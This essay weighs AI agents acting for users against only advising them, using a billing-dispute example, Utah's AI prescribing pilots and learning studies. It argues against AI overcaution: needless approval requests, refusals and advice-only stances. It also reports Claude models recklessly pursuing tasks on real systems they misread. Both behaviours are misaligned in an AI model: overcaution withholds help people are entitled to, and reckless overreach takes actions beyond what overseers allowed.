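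The trader example shows that facilitated harm matters, which the harm-side asymmetry doesn't deny. The trader also foresees what the dictator will do, whereas the agent knows nothing about the remote effects of a refund. But this reply is incomplete, because not all remote harms result from deliberate choices. On Hart and Honoré's principle, a future driver who loses concentration and hits someone wouldn't break the causal connection.

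Another option is to ignore unforeseeable effects, as James Lenman proposes. MacAskill and Mogensen object that there is no fixed probability below which a harm stops mattering. A risk small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be too large when a million are. A designer could avoid choosing a cutoff by letting unforeseeable harms and benefits cancel before applying the weight. This makes sense if the weight is meant to correct an agent's overconfidence, since the agent has no estimate of these effects to be overconfident about. It is harder to justify if the weight reflects a moral truth about harm, which would presumably hold for unforeseeable harms too.

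Or one might say, in the spirit of Unruh's reply, that filing is acceptable because it improves every patient's prospects. MacAskill and Mogensen answer this kind of reply with a case from Frances Kamm, in which an AI controls an ambulance. The AI prevents the ambulance from stopping for someone in its way if a greater number of patients on board would die as a result. Everyone in town is equally likely to need the ambulance or to be in its path, so everyone's chances of survival improve. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

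Many people will agree about the ambulance, but its AI prevents it from stopping even when stopping would spare the person in front of it. The billing agent, by contrast, harms someone by accident while trying to help them. Towns also run ordinary ambulances, even though people know that they sometimes hit someone. So Kamm's case supports a rule against knowingly sacrificing one person for others, but not giving extra weight to every accident an agent might cause.

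Doing nothing may not be a safe choice either. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss Jonathan Bennett's case of an earthquake that throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you lie still, you do more than allow the death. They suspect such cases are unusual, but AI agents may face them fairly often in the middle of a task. For example, an agent might withdraw a patient's original dispute to replace it with a better one, then stop out of caution before submitting the replacement. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict. It also asks them to prepare for interruptions before taking irreversible steps, for example by making backups and writing down how to reverse what they have done.

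### Needless caution and overreach

OpenAI treats unhelpfulness as a failure rather than a safe default. It wants its models to refuse a request only when its rules or a higher-ranking instruction require it. In one example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster. OpenAI wants the assistant to decline to help with the forgery but offer to explain how to appeal an insurance decision or approach a hospital's billing department, and it counts a bare refusal as a violation.

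The company also considers it impractical to confirm every step of a long task, and warns that users who must keep approving trivial actions may start approving everything automatically. A one-sided weight could contribute to this problem, because an agent that overestimates the harm it might do will ask for approval too often. The patient might then click past an important warning without reading it.

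OpenAI's rules are still one-sided in another respect. A model must refuse some requests because they could cause harm, but it may not act without instructions just because that could do good. Models should not directly pursue even benefits to humanity as a whole unless explicitly told to. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added its principles on autonomy and side effects in September 2025, after it released an agent that could act for users. The same update changed how models refuse, to make their answers more useful near safety limits.

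OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow these rules yet. It now tests models on scenarios covering as much of the document as possible, and thinks the results show broad improvement over time. But an overall compliance score doesn't show how often an agent was too cautious. Counting refused requests wouldn't show this either, because a billing agent that gives good advice hasn't refused to help, even if the patient would have been $280 better off had the agent filed. To measure that error, a developer could randomly assign consenting patients to filing or advice and compare how much money each group ends up with.

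Agents also make the opposite error. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that some Claude models had misread evidence that they were acting on real systems and had recklessly pursued their tasks. Extra weight on direct benefits could plausibly encourage this behavior, because it would make finishing a task look more valuable than it is.

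If agents tend to underestimate the harm they might do, developers have a good practical reason to use a one-sided weight. Tripling the harm from a 5% risk of error has the same effect as assuming the risk is 15%. If the agent estimates its risk at 5% but the true risk is 15%, filing is worth only $100, and the weight leads the agent to the right choice. But this justifies the weight only as a correction for a known bias. Once the developer has measured the true risk, it should give the agent that figure and drop the weight, because the weight would make the agent too cautious wherever its estimates were already accurate.

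### Widening permission in stages

A developer can measure an agent's risk of error by letting it act under supervision and relaxing the supervision as results come in. Utah began such a program in October 2026. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about medical history and prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. It refers patients with severe or complicated acne to a human doctor.

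The AI's permission to act widens in three stages. Doctors are involved in each of the first 100 prescriptions. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and doctors review them afterwards, until it reaches 500. From then on, doctors review only a sample. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, requires more reviews before each stage ends. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The extra review seems sensible, since those drugs treat conditions as different as diabetes and depression.

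The rarer the mistakes, the more cases a stage needs to measure them. If doctors found no serious errors in 100 acne prescriptions, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3%. After 500 without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream but not for a drug that can kill. For the billing agent, 100 disputes might be enough, because filing beats advice whenever the mistake rate is below 12%. If reviewers found five mistakes in those 100, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 10%. An agent that permanently gave direct harms a weight of 3 would need a rate below 4%, so it would keep advising even after the trial had shown that patients would do better if it filed.

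By the same figures, supervision should decrease as the agent's error rate falls. If a reviewer catches every mistake, reviewing a dispute saves the patient $200 on average when the error rate is 5%, but only $40 when it is 1%. A $100 review is therefore worth paying for at first but not later. An agent that gives direct harms a weight of 3 and has a 5% error rate would accept a review costing up to $480, because without one it would only give advice. If the review cost more than $200, the agent would spend more on the review than the review saved.

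Staged permission can still let errors through. Patients in later stages may have problems that didn't come up in the first few hundred cases, and a new version of the model may make different mistakes. Reviewers can also miss errors, particularly if they check each case quickly. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said of Utah's earlier pilot that the state had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. He and other experts want AI prescribing systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, though they don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing.

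Caution has a downside here too. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that AI will matter most in healthcare when it helps people who would otherwise go without care. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, every delay leaves some of those people untreated. Utah's plan accounts for this by letting the AI prescribe from the start, with a doctor's involvement, instead of limiting it to advice until someone has proved it safe.

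Liability can create this one-sided weighting even if no designer chooses it. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming or limiting the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. This protects patients and gives the company a strong reason to prevent mistakes. But *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month, so the company collects only a small payment for each patient it helps.

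A billing company with similar prices would have a strong incentive to advise rather than file. If it charged $5 per dispute and had to cover its agent's mistakes, it would lose $195 on average each time the agent filed, although the patient would gain $700. If it wasn't liable for mistakes patients made when following its advice, it would make $5 each time it advised. The company could fix this by charging $250 for filing, which would cover the cost of mistakes and still leave the patient $450 better off on average.

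## What does the user lose or gain when the AI does the work?

The main support for the advice-first view is that patients who fight their own bills may gain skill and achieve something themselves. Counting only refunds, mistakes and fees leaves out both benefits. The skill is easier to test than the achievement, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people can do alone.

### Do people learn less when the AI does the task?

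*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) compared an AI that acts with one that advises, whereas most experiments compare people who have an AI with people who don't. In the study, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Each was randomly assigned either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so students with the chatbot had to write the code themselves or adapt the snippets. The students then answered questions about their own code, mostly from memory. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add new features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help them.

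Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but did much worse on the questions (Cohen's d was above 0.80). The two groups added the new features about equally well. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that the agent left students with better code to build on but less understanding of it, and that these two effects canceled out. Similarly, a patient whose agent has won a dispute might have a good letter to reuse but little idea of why it worked.

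The chatbot in this study was a deliberately limited adviser that couldn't see the students' code and had instructions to refuse anything beyond help with syntax. Most real advisers will do far more of the thinking if asked.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments on an adviser of that kind, with 1,222 people. Participants solved problems with or without a chatbot in a sidebar. They entered every answer themselves, but those with the chatbot could ask it for the solutions, which it already had. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems, which participants could skip without penalty.

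| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analyzed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants who had copied the AI's answers. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment was too small to distinguish from zero. All three experiments tested people within minutes, so they don't show whether the effect lasts.

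In the second experiment, 61% of those with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because the groups probably differed in ability or motivation, even though they had done about equally well beforehand. The 12% who had the chatbot but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, and it can't have helped them if they ignored it. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Liu and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. High school students who practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and a version designed to guide them partly prevented this.

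*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to Anthropic's summary, the 52 participants were mostly junior. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. They finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be chance. Four people who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are too small to prove much, but the last two people show that someone can let an AI do the work and still understand it.

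AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed some students to use AI and then tested everyone without it. Students who had been allowed AI immediately scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%, and also wrote better essays without AI. Both groups studied for about the same time, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching.

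Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with the AI and 9% as having it do the work for them. The students who had the AI do the work submitted better essays than students without AI in the first session, but had lost that advantage a week later. There were probably fewer than ten of them, so this comparison is weak too.

Other results are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study that found an immediate benefit from AI but no detectable change in skill afterwards. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), students whose AI gave guided hints did 45% better than a baseline group and didn't find the work more demanding. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill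 Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more AI help when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was removed, perhaps partly because weaker solvers ask more often.

On this evidence, what people learn seems to depend mostly on how much of the thinking they do. This weakens the advice-first view, because an adviser can do almost all of the thinking for them.

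### Hints and full solutions

In social psychology, *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations* (Nadler and Halabi, 2006) draws a similar distinction between dependency-oriented help, which provides a full solution, and autonomy-oriented help, such as a hint or instructions, which lets people solve the problem themselves. A chatbot that writes a finished letter gives dependency-oriented help, even if the patient sends it. A filing agent that shows the patient how it spotted the wrong charge gives both kinds of help.

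In one experiment, 56 students at an Israeli high school each got three arithmetic problems that, unknown to them, had no solution. For each problem, they could ask a student at a more prestigious school for the answer or a hint, or refuse help. The researchers told half the students that the gap between the schools was closing and the other half that it was stable. Some students also read an article praising their own school, which strengthened their attachment to it.

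Students who had read the article and thought the gap was closing never asked for a full answer. On average, they refused help on 1.31 of the three problems and asked for a hint on the other 1.69. The other groups asked for full answers on 1.20 to 1.43 problems, and for hints about as often. So people don't always prefer help that preserves their independence. These students rejected full answers when accepting them meant depending on a rival they hoped to catch up with. A patient who lets an AI handle some paperwork usually isn't competing with it, though someone who takes pride in managing their own affairs might still dislike the help.

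Helpers can also misjudge which kind of help to give. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014), describing later research by Nadler and Lily Chernyak-Hai, warns that people tend to give less useful help to those who need it more. An AI that taught confident patients to file but filed for hesitant ones might repeat this mistake, since the hesitant patients would never learn to do it themselves. But filing for them is more useful if they would otherwise give up.

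### Does the user lose credit?

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that using generative AI makes it harder to deserve credit for a good outcome but no harder to deserve blame for a bad one. A person can deserve blame just for being careless, but to deserve credit they have to make an effort, show some talent or sacrifice something, and AI reduces the need for all three. Suppose a patient glances at an AI-written letter asking a hospital for a refund, then sends it. The patient deserves little credit if the letter wins the refund, but if it falsely accuses the hospital of fraud, they are as much to blame as if they had written it themselves.

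*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary people judge this way. It surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore about Robin, who either writes a blog post without AI, generates it with a standard language model, or generates it with a personalized model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. Robin skims the post and publishes it, and it causes either a lot of benefit or a lot of harm. Each participant read one version and rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points AI use added or removed, compared with writing the post without AI.

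| Country | Credit, standard AI | Credit, personalized AI | Blame, standard AI | Blame, personalized AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using the standard model reliably reduced Robin's credit in all three countries, but using the personalized model didn't. AI use had no reliable effect on blame in the United States or China, as the theory predicts, but British participants blamed Robin more for using either model. Singapore isn't in the table because a programming error spoiled the two versions without AI. People there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalized model than the standard one. The difference was also 17.6 points in the United States and 14.3 in the United Kingdom, but only 5.1 in China, which could be chance.

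Participants in every country also gave Robin more blame for harm than credit for benefit. Earp and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because they measured credit and blame on different scales.

In no version of the experiment did an AI publish the post by itself, so the results don't show whether a user loses more credit to an agent than to an adviser. Some participants said they gave Robin low ratings because Robin had made little effort. If effort is the reason, a patient who only authorizes a filing would presumably get even less credit than Robin. But Robin regained most of the lost credit by using the personalized model, which required no extra work that day, apparently because people counted Robin's earlier writing. A patient who gave a filing agent their own careful notes might likewise keep much of the credit.

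Credit that the user loses doesn't automatically go to the AI, so there may be nobody to praise for that part of the result.

### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, worry about this outcome in the workplace. They use "achievement gap" for cases where automation produces something valuable that no worker can claim as an achievement. They consider an achievement greater if the result is more valuable, the person contributed significantly and not just by luck, it cost them more time or effort, and they acted voluntarily. They don't treat the last two conditions as strictly necessary. For example, Mozart's operas would be great achievements even if he wrote them easily.

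A filing agent seems to create such a gap, because the refund is as valuable as ever but the patient has contributed little and put in almost no effort. The patient's Shapley value is higher when the agent files, but that measure doesn't account for effort. Advice seems to avoid the gap because it leaves the patient with work to do.

Danaher and Nyholm distinguish between people who direct machines and people who follow their orders. Engineers who design a car for robots to build keep the creative part of the work, while people who build a car that an algorithm designed have less to be proud of. Their real example is a warehouse worker who follows a route that software has planned. A patient who copies out an AI's letter and reads its script over the phone is more like the warehouse worker. A patient who finds the wrong charge and chooses the argument is more like the engineers, and has arguably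 achieved more, even if an AI agent submits it.

Directing a machine isn't always much of an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm point out that the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, can't claim its winning moves as their own. Similarly, a patient who only tells an agent to "get this charge removed" can't claim much credit for the agent's argument.

An AI also can't give someone an achievement by making their task harder for no reason. Danaher and Nyholm accept that arbitrary effort doesn't count as an achievement, and that finding an easier way to do something can itself be one. If an agent could file the dispute in a minute, the patient wouldn't gain much by spending the evening on hold. Advice is more likely to produce an achievement when the patient has something worthwhile to do, such as working out what the hospital got wrong or standing up to a billing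 office that had intimidated them.

### People who just want the refund

Many patients don't want to get better at disputing bills. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, even students who had used the chatbot said they would prefer an agent for new tasks, rating the agent 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. They rated being able to switch between the two at 4.1. These preferences don't seem to come from misjudging how much they were learning, since students who thought they understood their code less well did worse on the test.

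Defenders of the advice-first view can reply that people often choose convenience over their long-term interests. One student, for example, rarely checked the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". That is a good reason for an AI to offer a lesson, but not to refuse to do the task. An AI that will only advise also takes away the user's choice to hand the job over.

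Other people can't act on advice at all. If an AI only advises a patient who is too ill to write letters, the patient won't get the refund or learn from seeking it. Advice may also favor people who already know more. Students who had done better on a web development quiz built better games with the chatbot, but prior knowledge made no clear difference with the agent. So the least capable patients might benefit least from an AI that only advises.

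Filing also saves the patient time. After allowing for mistakes, filing was worth $280 more to the patient than advice. If writing the letter and making the calls takes two hours, and the patient values their time at $25 an hour, the difference rises to $330. Suppose the advice also teaches the patient enough to raise their chance of winning a dispute alone from 20% to 35%. The lesson is then worth $150 each time they face another wrong $1,000 charge without an AI, so advice is the better choice if they will face at least three such charges. If advice worked as well and as safely as filing, its only disadvantage would be the $50 of lost time, and one more charge would be enough to make it the better choice.

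This calculation depends heavily on the patient having no AI the next time. If the agent is still available, it wins 90% of disputes whether or not the patient has learned anything, and the skill is useful mainly for checking the agent's work. If a patient who understood billing could catch half of the agent's $4,000 mistakes, which occur in 5% of disputes, the skill would be worth $100 per dispute. Shen and Tamkin's participants may have failed to develop this kind of skill when they used AI, because the gap between those with and without AI was largest on questions about finding errors.

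An agent could also file the dispute first and explain it afterwards. The patient would get the better chance of a refund and could skip the explanation if they weren't interested. But they would miss the practice of filing it themselves, which may be an important part of learning. Liu and colleagues suspect that people give up sooner after using AI partly because they don't find out what they can do by working through difficulties alone.

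### Is advice itself worth more?

Advice is therefore worth more than filing when the patient can act on it, it leaves them some real thinking to do, and the skill or achievement they gain outweighs the extra time and lower chance of success. This will often be true for students and people learning a job, but less often for someone with a single wrong bill.

Defenders of the equal-weight view can accept all of this because they already include the lesson and the lost time in the total. Giving facilitated benefits extra weight would count the lesson twice.

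A weight also misvalues the lesson when the size of the refund changes. Multiplying facilitated benefits by 1.15 adds $150 to a $1,000 refund, which matches the value of the lesson if the patient will use it once. But it adds $1,500 to a $10,000 refund, although the patient may have learned the same thing.

Achievement fits the advice-first view better than skill does. On Danaher and Nyholm's account, a more valuable result makes for a greater achievement, other things being equal, so this part of the bonus could reasonably grow with the refund. Also, if an agent files the dispute, the patient can't have the achievement of winning it alone, however well the agent explains what it did. The way a benefit is delivered can therefore determine whether the achievement exists.

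But this doesn't make a refund won through advice more valuable in itself. The patient's achievement is an additional benefit, and its value depends on what they did. Copying out a finished letter adds very little, while directing an agent skillfully may add more. A designer who can't measure this value might give advice a small bonus as a rule of thumb, but that bonus would favor the copied letter, which counts as advice, over the skillfully directed agent.

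The advice-first view is stronger as a claim about praise. But an AI that patiently teaches someone who wants to learn would deserve admiration for noticing what that person wanted, and for the same reason, so could one that immediately files an exhausted patient's paperwork.
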